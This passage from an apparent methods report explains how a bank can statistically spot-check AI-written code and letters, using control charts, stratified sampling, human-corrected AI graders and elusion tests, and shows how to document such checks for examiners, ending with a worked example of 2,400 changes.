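If the defect rate p is constant and items are independent, the gaps between defects follow a geometric distribution with a mean of (1 − p)/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. At a rate of 0.5%, the mean is 199 sound items and the standard deviation is almost the same. An ordinary control chart sets its lower limit three standard deviations below the mean, which here would be below zero, so no gap could be short enough to raise an alarm.

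A bank can set the limit by probability instead, as *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025) does for pipeline accidents. Suppose the alarm goes off whenever one of the ten items after a defect is also defective. At a defect rate of 0.5%, the chance of this after any given defect is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. The average wait for a false alarm is one divided by this chance, or about 20.45 defects. At one defect per 200 items, that is about 4,090 items.

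If the rate rises to 2%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. The average wait is then about 5.5 defects, or about 273 items at one defect in every 50. The wait starts at the first defect after the change, which takes another 50 items on average to appear, so reviewers read about 320 items before the chart shows the change.

The table assumes that they read 60 random items a month:

| Alarm if the next defect comes within | Average wait for a false alarm at 0.5% | Items read before noticing a rise to 2% | Months |
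|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 11 years | 570 | 9.5 |
| 10 items | 5.7 years | 320 | 5.4 |
| 20 items | 2.9 years | 200 | 3.3 |
| 40 items | 1.5 years | 140 | 2.3 |

During the 5.4 months in the second row, a tool that writes 1,000 changes a month would produce about 107 defective ones instead of 27. The wait could also be much longer than average. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) gives a formula for the standard deviation of the wait, which is nearly as large as the average in this example. If reviewers recognise only 60% of defective items, the average wait increases to more than a year.

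The 59-item acceptance plan reacts faster than the chart but gives far more false alarms. It rejects 70% of batches at a 2% defect rate, so the first rejection comes after about 1.4 months on average. It also rejects about a quarter of batches at a 0.5% defect rate, so one rejection is weak evidence that the tool has changed.

The bank can shorten the delay by reviewing more items. At 300 items a month, the delay in the second row falls to about a month. The bank can also chart an outcome it observes for every item, such as whether engineers had to undo a change. At 1,000 changes a month, 320 items take about ten days. This measure includes only problems that someone noticed after release, so it can supplement the reviewers' findings but not replace them.

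The chart needs a reliable starting defect rate, which takes longer to estimate when defects are rare. If the fifth defect turns up at the 1,000th item, the simple estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, but Park and Wang show that this method overestimates on average. Their unbiased formula gives 4/999, or 0.4%. Clustering can also cause false alarms, because two defects from one bad template may be close together in the reading order. Reviewers should therefore read the items in random order and check whether the defects that trigger an alarm share a cause.

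When the bank knows it has changed the model, it should review a fresh sample of 60 items rather than wait for the chart. The old starting rate no longer applies, and reviewers can read the sample in about ten hours.

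## Can risk ranking and AI graders reduce the human checks needed?

Reviewers can use a risk ranking to decide which items to read first. An AI grader, which is an AI system that scores or flags another AI system's output, can also point to a suspected defect. Both can save a lot of reading when the aim is to find and repair defects, or to estimate a fairly common defect rate. They help much less in showing that rare defects are absent from the unflagged items, because the rule of three still determines how many items humans must read without finding a defect.

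### Sampling each risk class separately

Suppose a bank's AI tools wrote 10,000 code changes last quarter, of which 2,000 touch payments or customer data and 8,000 do not. In stratified sampling, the bank draws a random sample from each of these two groups, called strata, and combines the results.

If the bank has time for 300 readings, it could divide them in proportion to the size of each stratum, which gives 60 and 240. This guarantees that the riskier class gets its share, but the overall estimate is only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample of 300.

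The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a better rule in 1934. Readings should be proportional to the size of the stratum times the standard deviation of its verdicts, because a stratum where nearly every item is sound needs fewer readings to pin down. For yes/no verdicts with a defect rate p, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)). If the bank expects defect rates of 10% and 1%, the calculation is:

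| Stratum | Changes | Expected defect rate | Standard deviation | Changes × standard deviation | Readings out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and customer data | 2,000 | 10% | 0.300 | 600 | 129 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 1% | 0.099 | 796 | 171 |

A simple random sample would need about 419 readings to match the precision of these 300. If the riskier changes take longer to read, the bank can also divide each product by the square root of the reading time per change.

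Neyman's rule depends on guesses about the defect rates. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, with one exception. If the bank guesses that a stratum has no defects, the rule assigns it no readings, and the bank then knows nothing about 80% of its changes. A minimum number of readings for every stratum prevents this.

The rule is also better for estimating the defect rate than for bounding it when reviewers find no defects. If all 300 sampled changes are sound, a simple random sample gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the defect rate for the whole batch. The Neyman sample gives 1.4%, because the defects could all be in the larger stratum, where reviewers read relatively few of the changes. But its upper bound for the riskier stratum is 2.3%, compared with 4.9% under proportional allocation. A bank that mainly worries about payments may still prefer the Neyman sample.

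### Weighting the results back to the batch

Suppose the reviewers find 13 defective changes among the 129 and two among the 171, which is 15 out of 300, or 5%. That figure partly reflects the bank's choice to read a larger share of the risky changes, so it is not a reliable estimate of the batch's defect rate.

To correct for this, the analyst weights each sampled change by the number of changes it represents. Each sampled payment change represents 15.5 changes (2,000/129), and every other sampled change represents 46.8 (8,000/171). The estimate is 13 × 15.5 + 2 × 46.8, or about 295 defective changes, which is 3.0% of the batch.

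Unweighted figures also distort trends. If the bank goes back to proportional allocation next quarter and quality stays the same, it will find about eight defective changes in 300, and its reported defect rate will fall from 5% to just under 3%.

Weighting works only if every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A sample of only the 300 changes with the highest risk scores fails this condition, so it supports no conclusion about the other changes, just as the OCC examiners' 24 hand-picked loans supported none about the other loans.

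### How auditors sample dollars instead of invoices

Auditors who test account balances often care more about how much money is misstated than how many invoices are wrong. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw individual dollars and check the invoice that contains each one, so each draw is 100 times as likely to select a $50,000 invoice as a $500 one.

Suppose an AI tool has drafted 10,000 refund letters worth $6 million in total, and an auditor wants to sample 60 of those dollars. Dividing $6 million by 60 gives an interval of $100,000. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first interval, takes every 100,000th dollar from there, and checks the refund that contains each one. Any refund of $100,000 or more is sure to be selected. If all the refunds checked are correct, the rule of three applies to dollars, and the auditor can say with 95% confidence that overpayments are less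 than 5% of the total, or $300,000.

A partial error counts in proportion to the share of the amount that is wrong. If one $2,000 refund should have been $1,000, half of it is wrong, so the numerator rises halfway from 3 toward 4.7, and the upper bound becomes about $387,000.

Neyman allocation and monetary-unit sampling both direct reviewers towards the items that matter most, but they support different claims. A monetary-unit sample with no errors puts an upper bound on the total dollar error but gives little information about the number of bad letters. If 4,000 of the letters each wrongly granted $10, the total error would be only $40,000, and a sample of 60 dollars would probably miss all of them. The method is also weak at finding amounts that are too low, and it can never select a refund wrongly recorded as $0.

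Code has no dollar value, and the number of changed lines is a poor substitute because a one-line configuration change can do more harm than a long one. The value of the payments that pass through a piece of code might work instead, if the bank knows it.

### Correcting an AI grader with a human sample

An AI grader can judge all 10,000 changes overnight. If the bank simply reports the grader's defect rate, any bias in the grader goes straight into the result, however many items it judged. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human-checked random sample to measure the grader's error and subtract it:

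estimated defect rate = grader's rate on the unread items − (grader's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

For example, humans read 500 of the 10,000 changes at random and find 25 defective, or 5%. The grader flagged 35 of the same 500, or 7%, made up of 20 of the defective changes and 15 sound ones. It flags 8% of the other 9,500. The grader overstated the rate by two percentage points on the sample, so the estimate is 8% − 2%, or 6%. The 95% interval is:

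estimate ± 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

Here V₁ is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the human's, n is the number of items humans read, V₂ is the variance of the grader's verdicts, and N is the number of unread items. Since N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from V₁, so the interval is narrower than one based on the human sample alone when V₁ is smaller than the variance of the human verdicts.

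With yes/no verdicts and few defects, the grader narrows the interval if it disagrees with humans on a smaller share of items than the share that is defective. In the example, it disagrees on 4% of items and 5% are defective, so the interval narrows slightly. If only 1% were defective, a grader that agreed with humans on 98% of items would widen the interval, because its 2% disagreement rate would exceed the defect rate.

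Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the grader a weight λ (lambda), which the analyst calculates from the data:

estimated defect rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the unread items − grader's rate on the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the earlier estimator, and a λ of 0 ignores the grader. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. In the example the best λ is about 0.53:

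| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only, 500 items | 5.0% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Grader only | 8.0% | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| Grader corrected by humans, λ = 1 | 6.0% | 4.2% to 7.8% |
| Grader corrected by humans, λ = 0.53 | 5.5% | 4.1% to 7.0% |

The narrowest interval in the table is also the least trustworthy because it does not account for the grader's errors. With the tuned weight, the 500 human readings combined with the grader give about the same precision as 846 human readings alone.

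Savings of this size occur with real data. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) tested a related method on human judgements of nine AI systems, each with 274 to 300 human labels. The method needed between 129 and 241 human labels per system to match the interval from the full set.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to use the weighted estimator in a spot-check to test whether the failure rate is below a set threshold. The guarantee holds only if humans read a random sample and the grader is independent of that sample. If a team adjusts the grader's prompt until the grader agrees with the 500 human verdicts, the team needs a fresh sample to measure the grader's error.

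### How many human reviews an AI judge can replace

Kim (2026) argues in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that agreement between AI graders and humans varies too much to justify a common practice, in which teams check a grader against a few human ratings, find good agreement, and then rely on the grader alone. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and the AI grader ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

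Kim proposes a two-stage design in which an AI judge rates every item and humans rate a random subsample. The analysis uses both sets to estimate how humans would have rated every item. The estimator replaces each missing human rating with a prediction from the judge's rating, then corrects for the errors seen in the subsample, weighting each sampled item by one over its chance of selection. The investigator sets those chances, so the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts badly.

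The number of human reviews then depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If n* is the number of human reviews that would be enough without a judge, and N is the number of items the judge rates, Kim's variance formula can be solved for the human reviews needed:

human reviews = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

| Human reviews needed without a judge | R² | Items the judge rates | Human reviews needed with the judge |
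|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.7 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 200 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 400 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 400 | 92 |

More AI ratings can't reduce the number of human reviews below n* × (1 − R²). In the first row that minimum is 60, so the 2,000 AI ratings already achieve nearly all of the possible reduction. A weak AI judge still saves some human reviews, which is why Kim doesn't require high agreement before using one.

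Reviewers can also check more items where the judge is least reliable. In Kim's example, two groups of 500 items have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is the precision of 200 human reviews. The smallest design that meets this target needs 94 human reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. This applies Neyman's rule to the judge's errors instead of the defects. Kim contrasts it with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of its reviews in the group where the judge is already good. Reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 101, so the best allocation saves only seven reviews. In Kim's comparisons with equal shares, the saving reaches 12.9% when the judge's reliability varies greatly between groups, but barely exceeds 2% when it varies moderately.

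These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and they depend on an R² estimated in a pilot study. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.3, the 65 human reviews in the first row give the precision of about 92 reviews instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The method also assumes the human ratings are correct, so it doesn't correct for defects that reviewers miss.

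### Why graders help little with rare defects

For yes/no verdicts, R² follows from the defect rate, the share of defective items that the grader flags and the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. Since the human reviews can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), R² is also the largest share of them that the grader can save:

| Defect rate | Defective items flagged | Sound items flagged | Largest possible saving in human reviews |
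|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 41% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The same grader that reduces human reviews by two-thirds at a 20% defect rate barely reduces them at 0.1%. When defects are rare, most flags are false alarms. At a 1% defect rate, the grader in the third row flags 90 defective changes in 10,000 along with 495 sound ones, so only about 15% of the flagged changes are defective.

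Removing false alarms helps a great deal, as the last row shows, but only human readings can reveal the defects that the grader misses. If the grader misses a kind of defect that affects 0.2% of changes, a sample of 500 changes read by humans has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The correction is then calculated as if the grader had missed nothing, and the interval is too narrow.

*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) studies methods that also use a model's predictions to choose which items humans label. On a dataset of rare events, it reports "severe undercoverage", meaning that the confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than their stated confidence level.

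Another approach is to assume limits on how often the grader misses failures or raises false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) bases these limits on data about the grader's behaviour. Its estimates were more precise when human labels were scarce, but had a small bias. A supervisor could challenge the limits much like a Bayesian prior. For rare, serious defects, an exact upper bound on defects among the unflagged items is easier to defend.

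### The elusion test

Lawyers have used such a check, called an elusion test, for years. In a US lawsuit, each side must search its files for documents that the other side has requested, and keyword searches or machine-learning tools narrow down millions of files. In an elusion test, humans read a random sample of the documents that the search left out (the "null set") to estimate what share of them are relevant (the "elusion").

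Without it, people tend to overrate their searches. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. But 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good to anyone who read only those documents.

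In *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether a drug company should sample its null set, the documents that a keyword search did not return. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. The company argued that sampling would be expensive but offered no evidence. The court found the sampling reasonable and proportionate for a case that probably involved millions of documents.

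Those two figures lead to a sample of 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says e-discovery developed an "odd fixation" on this number. The 2% margin assumes that half the documents are relevant, so it is the wrong way to describe a test for rare ones. If none of the 2,399 documents is relevant, the sample rules out an elusion above about 0.125%, whereas a margin of two percentage points would allow 2%, or 20,000 missed documents in a null set of a million.

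Here is the same test for AI-written code. A grader flags 500 of 10,000 changes as suspicious. Humans read all 500 and repair the defects they confirm. The other 9,500 are the null set, and the bank wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of them are defective. The detection formula gives the number of clean readings:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6, so 598 items

If all 598 sampled changes are clean, at most 47 of the 9,500 unflagged changes are defective. Humans will have read 1,098 changes in total, which takes 183 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 1,667 hours for the whole batch. The bank could sample about 25 fewer changes if its calculation accounted for no change being read twice. It would need to sample nearly 1,000 if reviewers recognised only 60% of defects.

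A sample of 598 clean items supports a 0.5% claim for any batch, so the grader does not reduce the number of human checks needed, but it does make the claim more likely to be true. Suppose the batch began with 170 defective changes and the grader flagged 150 of them. A random sample of 598 from the original batch would have contained about ten defective changes. The null set contains only 20 in total, a rate of 0.21%.

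Even so, a sample of 598 has only a 27% chance of containing none of those 20, or 52% if ten are left. A bank that expects its grader to miss a few should therefore plan a larger sample that allows for one or two defects, as in the acceptance plans for whole batches. If the sample contains a defect, the bank should find out why the grader missed it, change the grader, rerun it on the whole batch and draw a new sample from the items it leaves unflagged.

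A poor grader can also have a low elusion. If humans confirmed 150 defects among the flagged changes and at most 47 remain among the unflagged changes, the grader found at least 76% of the total. If they confirmed only five, the grader may have found only about 10%, even with the same clean sample.

ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, says that an elusion sample by itself can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read. Reviewers can wrongly dismiss relevant documents that the tool found. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a tool finds 70% of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the whole process finds 49%. At the bank, a second person should therefore recheck a random sample of the flagged changes that reviewers cleared.

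A random sample can also miss a small group of similar documents. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, the judge ordered an elusion test, which samples the documents a search left out (the null set), and told Deal Genius to disclose the sizes of the null set and the sample, according to the opinion on FindLaw. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites the case as one where running another search term on the null set cast doubt on the test. If someone can name a likely gap, a targeted search may find it much faster than random reading.

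### A simulation with benefit payments

AI flags could save far more work when the aim is to fix errors before they do harm. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. The rate is the total of overpaid and underpaid dollars as a share of all benefits.

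The simulation compared three ways to choose what staff check before a payment goes out. Under risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by likelihood of error and staff search the riskiest ones. Under AI-based review, an AI tool flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. Under the combined approach, staff check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

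| Approach | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 that started at or above it |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk ranking only | 25 |
| Combined | 26 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median. In states such as Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after staff had checked every AI flag. The simulated tool compares documents and calculations, so it can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Ordinary review of the unflagged cases found some of those errors.

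Chohlas-Wood's simulation used assumed figures for the AI tool instead of running one. It assumed that the tool would flag 80% of detectable errors and that 80% of its flags would be real. Staff would check each flag in five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. An hour spent on flags would then correct nearly eight errors, and an hour of ordinary checks would correct only three even if every part checked contained an error. Much of the tool's cost advantage therefore follows from the assumptions, and the costs exclude building the tool.

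The combined approach stayed cheaper than risk-based review in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. The AI-only results were less stable. The tool brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which kinds of error it could detect. For a bank considering relying on flags alone, the main concern is the assumption about which errors the tool can detect, and an elusion test is the way to check it.

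### Does testing everything make sampling obsolete?

Some auditors think AI will end the need for samples. In an article for ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, Ashwathama Rajendran argues that annual tests of 25 items can't provide assurance over a system that releases code several times a day. He wants continuous tests of the full population instead. AI tools could compare every contract with the code that implements it, or every security policy with the settings in use. He expects a sample of 25 transactions to seem outdated within a few years.

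Where a requirement is exact, an automated check is better than any sampling plan at finding rare defects of a known kind. For example, if every refund in a letter must match the amount in the ledger, a program can compare all 10,000 refunds every day and find a single mismatch that a sample of 60 would almost certainly miss.

But testing every item removes only sampling error. Suppose an AI test checks 10,000 changes, 100 of which are defective, and flags 70 of the defective ones plus 1% of the sound ones. It reports 169 defects, or 1.7%. After humans dismiss the false alarms, the figure falls to 0.7%, below the true rate of 1% because the test missed 30 defective changes. The test's output doesn't reveal those 30, so someone has to read a random sample of the items that passed, which is called an elusion test.

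*The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a 2021 critique of the e-discovery trade, extends the demand for validation to every method. It complains that vendors and commentators wanted to validate only the machine-learning tools and exempt keyword searches and manual review. It also accuses them of having "grossly exaggerated" how accurately a sample can measure what a search has found. Both complaints apply to code review, where testing an automated grader requires a human-checked sample, and a small sample still leaves a wide margin of error.

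Rajendran would also keep people involved. He would leave subjective judgements to them, send high-risk exceptions to experts and rerun tests whenever the AI model changes. The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of the remaining human work. People who review only exceptions can find the test's false alarms but not the defects it missed, so they also need to check some of the items it passed.

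In food assistance, a state's official error rate comes from a random sample of cases that auditors re-examine in depth, with new interviews and documents. This is true however the state uses AI to catch errors before payment.

As in any spot-check, the human sample doesn't have to grow with the number of items the test has passed. An exact comparison such as the refund check may need little more than a few planted errors and a look at which letters the program failed to read. An AI grader that judges whether code meets its requirements needs the full sample, and a new one after each change to its model or instructions.

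## What should the record for a supervisor contain?

The organisation should write a protocol that sets out the plan before anyone draws an item, and a report after the check that gives the results and every departure from the plan. An examiner who asks about the spot-check a year later has to judge it from the paperwork. A sheet that reads "60 changes checked, none defective" could come from an honest sample, from the third attempt, or from a sample that left out the difficult changes. The protocol and report should let the examiner tell these apart.

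The record should show that the bank wrote its protocol before drawing the sample, because a confidence level holds only if the reviewers would have followed the same rules whatever they found. An examiner can't check this if the bank wrote the rules down after seeing the results. A date typed at the top of a file proves little, so the bank should store the protocol where the review team can't edit it, or send a copy to internal audit before the draw.

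### What to fix before the draw

| Protocol entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Scope: systems, dates and kinds of item, including the kinds left out | The conclusion covers nothing else |
| Item list: its source, the date it freezes, and a check that it is complete | Nobody can draw an item that is missing from the list |
| Model version, settings, instructions and source documents | A change in any of these can start a new batch |
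| Defect definitions and severity grades | People find it harder to excuse a defect once they have defined it |
| Tolerable rate for each stratum, with the reason for choosing it | A supervisor who disagrees needs an argument to disagree with |
| Sample size, formula, confidence level, and assumptions about reviewer sensitivity and clustering | Someone else can redo the sum with other assumptions |
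| Source of the random seed, and the software | The supervisor can repeat the draw, and the bank can't pick among several |
| Reviewers, their qualifications, and who settles disagreements | A measured sensitivity applies only to the people measured |
| Rule for items that nobody can judge | Otherwise the team will invent one when it meets the first such item |
| Acceptance number, and what follows a pass or a failure | The bank decides before it knows what a failure will cost |

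The reason for the tolerable rate is the entry most likely to be weak. The PCAOB links the rate to how much other evidence the auditor has. An auditor who relies mainly on the sample might tolerate a rate of 5% or less, while one with other supporting tests might accept 10% or more. A bank can similarly argue that automated tests on every change justify a higher tolerable rate for low-risk code.

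It shouldn't simply borrow the auditors' percentages, though, because auditors use them for missed controls, and a wrong fee in a letter is an actual error. A missed control doesn't always lead to one. As the PCAOB notes, a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct.

### What to report afterwards

| Report entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| The frozen list, with a count and a version identifier for each item | Shows what the batch was |
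| The seed and the selected items, in the order of the draw | Shows that reviewers read the items the computer picked |
| For each item: reviewer, date, time spent, and a verdict on each requirement | Shows that someone did the work |
| Every finding, including those the second person dismissed | Lets an outsider disagree with the dismissal |
| Seeded defects: how many there were and how many reviewers found | Supports the assumed sensitivity |
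| Departures from the protocol, with dates, reasons and likely effect | Lets the reader judge whether the claim survives them |
| Results and upper bound for each stratum | A single figure for the whole batch can hide a bad stratum |
| The decision, and who took it | Shows whether the bank followed its own rule |
| Follow-up: repairs, cause, wider search, and who confirmed completion | A bank may promise repairs and not finish them |

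Auditors call a defective item a "deviation", so a bank can avoid confusion by calling changes to its plan "departures". Most reviews will have some. The claim still holds if a reviewer falls ill and another person from the approved list takes over, provided that the measured sensitivity covers both of them. But it may be invalid if the team replaced nine sampled items because their files were hard to open. The report needs to describe each departure in enough detail for the reader to judge whether it undermines the claim.

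### What auditors have to keep on file

The PCAOB's documentation rules are in *AS 1215*, not in its sampling standard. An amended version is due to take effect on December 15, 2026. *AS 1215* applies to auditors, not to a bank's engineers, but it is a good model because auditors also have to prove to an outsider that they did their checks.

Its central test is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job can understand what the team did, when, how much and with what results, and can find out who did the work and who reviewed it. A bank can easily run this test by asking an engineer in another department to use the file to repeat the draw, recalculate the upper bound and see whether they reach the same decision.

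Under the standard, the file for a random sample of checks should include the check numbers. For a systematic sample, the file needs only the starting point and interval, such as every 40th invoice from number 452. For code, the equivalent is the list of change identifiers and the random seed.

Auditors must also keep evidence that contradicts their conclusion and records of disagreements within the team. A spot-check record should likewise keep a concern even if the second person rejected it, along with the reason for the rejection. If that problem later harms a customer, the bank will know where its review went wrong.

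The PCAOB also requires auditors to assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, they can't delete anything, and any addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. If a piece of work is missing from the file, the auditor's spoken assurance that it was done isn't enough. A bank has its own retention periods to follow, but it could adopt the ban on deletions unchanged.

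ISA 530 is the international counterpart of the US sampling standard. The Irish audit regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), requires auditors to get evidence that the list they sample from is complete, investigate the cause of every deviation, and apply a stratum's result only to that stratum. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed revising three related standards, on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, but not ISA 530.

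Neither sampling standard gives a bank a complete decision rule. The PCAOB's example uses a sample of 60 and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low if the sample has no deviations, and unacceptably high if it has two or more. The example doesn't cover the case of one deviation. The exact upper bound in that case is 7.7%, so a bank that needs to rule out a true rate above 5% should treat one deviation as a failure and state this in the protocol.

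### Validation plans in lawsuits

In large US lawsuits, the two sides often put in writing how each will search its files and check the search. These plans are closer to a true protocol than an auditor's working papers are, because an opponent can read them and object before the work starts.

In 2018, for example, a federal court set out the validation method for an antitrust case about the price of chicken. A party that used machine learning had to draw 3,000 documents at random: 500 that its reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded without human review. A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 without seeing which group each came from or any earlier decisions about it.

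A bank can sample completed approvals the same way. It gives a second reader a mix of approved and rejected changes without saying which are which, so an earlier approval can't influence the verdict. Sampling the excluded documents is an elusion test, like having a person check changes that an AI grader didn't flag.

The court set no pass mark. It treated finding roughly 70% to 80% of the relevant documents as consistent with a good search but not as proof of one, which leaves the two sides room to argue. A bank is better off with a fixed acceptance number, because it has no opposing party to challenge its results, and the team that writes its protocol is often the team that wants the release to go ahead. Internal audit can provide that challenge by questioning the protocol and approving it before the sample is drawn.

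### What bank examiners may ask to see

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* (Tolomia, 2026) reports, citing Reuters and its three unnamed sources, that AI now comes up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The OCC framework creates no new duties. It has one component on documentation and auditability and another on internal audit and independent challenge. It doesn't prescribe a form for spot-check records, so the best guide is what law firms expect examiners to ask for.

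Crowell & Moring single out approval and intervention records as a way to show that human oversight worked. An approval record shows who allowed a change and when, and an intervention record shows that someone rejected, corrected or stopped something. Steptoe add testing and validation results, defined limits on what the AI may do alone, escalation and override procedures, and records of incidents and repairs. A completed spot-check report would be part of the testing results, but the bank would still need the other documents.

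The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* has the most demanding list. It suggests keeping enough evidence to reconstruct material outputs and actions, including the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. The bank has to save these as they occur, because an AI tool can give a different answer to the same prompt, and running it again a year later may not reproduce or explain a faulty change.

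Approval records alone don't prove that a review was more than what the OCC calls "a nominal click". A log with 1,000 approvals and no rejections could mean a very good tool or a very idle reviewer. These records are more convincing:

- The time each review took. At ten minutes per change, 186 changes take 31 hours, so a log in which one person approved them all in an afternoon answers the examiner's question.
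- Written answers to each requirement, with the source the reviewer checked. "Fee matches the price list of 1 July" takes more work to write than a tick.
- Rejections and corrections, with the code before and after.
- Results for seeded defects. A reviewer who found 18 of 20 planted defects was reading, even if there was nothing else to find.

The last of these is the hardest to fake. Reviewers can leave a file open without reading it, and they can have an AI tool fill in the written answers.

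Examiners may also compare what the tool did with what the bank allowed it to do. According to Crowell & Moring, activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure under the framework, even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if the bank allows its coding tool to edit internal reports and the tool also edits a login page correctly, a reviewer who looks only for faults in the code will pass that change. The protocol should therefore require checking every item on the list against the tool's permissions. A computer can do this for the whole batch, so this check doesn't need sampling.

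The record should also include evidence of follow-up. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a framework in which banks, after an AI error that affects customers, may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent verify that the correction is complete. A record showing only that the code was repaired would omit these steps.

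### A completed record for 2,400 changes

A hypothetical bank releases new code once a quarter. Its AI tool wrote 2,400 changes for the October release, all with the same model version and instructions, because the bank postponed an update to the tool until the quarter was over. The changes won't go live until the spot-check is finished.

The bank finishes its protocol in September. It will freeze the list on October 1, take the random seed from a public lottery on October 3, and count only serious defects. In test sessions over the past six months, its reviewers found and confirmed 89 of 100 seeded defects. The 95% interval for their sensitivity is about 81% to 94%, and the bank assumes 80% for planning.

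For the medium-risk changes, the bank wants to rule out a defect rate of 2%. At that rate, the chance that a random change leads to a finding is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.984) = 185.7, so 186 changes

For the low-risk changes, the tolerable rate is 5%, the chance of a finding is 4%, and the same formula gives a sample size of 74. The bank applies no design effect because it draws individual changes at random from the whole list and makes no claim about the tool's long-run defect rate.

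| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the changes affect | Accounts or data access | Customer notices or official reports | Internal tools and everything else |
| Changes in the stratum | 150 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Tolerable rate | None, because humans read everything | 2% | 5% |
| Changes read | 150, each by two people | 186 | 74 |
| Defective changes allowed | None unrepaired | 0 | 0 |
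| Defective changes found | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | Not applicable | 3.2% | Just under 5% |
| Decision | Release after repair | Hold, and read the other 564 | Release |

The 560 readings take about 93 hours. The bank reports one departure from the plan. A reviewer was ill for two days, so a colleague from the approved list, who had taken part in the same test sessions, read 19 of the low-risk changes.

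The bank leaves the three defects in the high-risk stratum out of the calculations for the other two strata, because the high-risk changes were never part of a sample. It also doesn't claim that the 150 changes are free of defects. Two readers who each catch 80% of defective changes would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but colleagues tend to miss the same things, so the real figure is probably lower.

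The defect in the medium-risk stratum is a change that drops some overdue loans from a monthly report. One finding in 186 gives an exact upper bound of 2.5% on the rate of defects that reviewers would recognise, or 3.2% after dividing by 0.8 to allow for defects they miss. Accounting for each change being read at most once would lower the 3.2% to 2.8%. The stratum fails because both figures are above the 2% limit.

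The best estimate of the defect rate is only about 0.7%, well below the limit, so the stratum may well be good enough. But even if only five of the 750 changes are defective, this plan rejects the stratum about two-thirds of the time. The bank accepted that risk in September when it chose the smallest possible sample. It could have planned to read 295 changes and allow one defect, but it can't switch to that plan now.

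So the bank holds all 750 changes and its reviewers read the other 564, which takes another 94 hours. They find three more defective changes, for a total of four. Two of these, like the first, came from an old data dictionary with the wrong definition of "overdue". The third has a different cause, so the bank would have missed it if it had searched only for errors from the dictionary.

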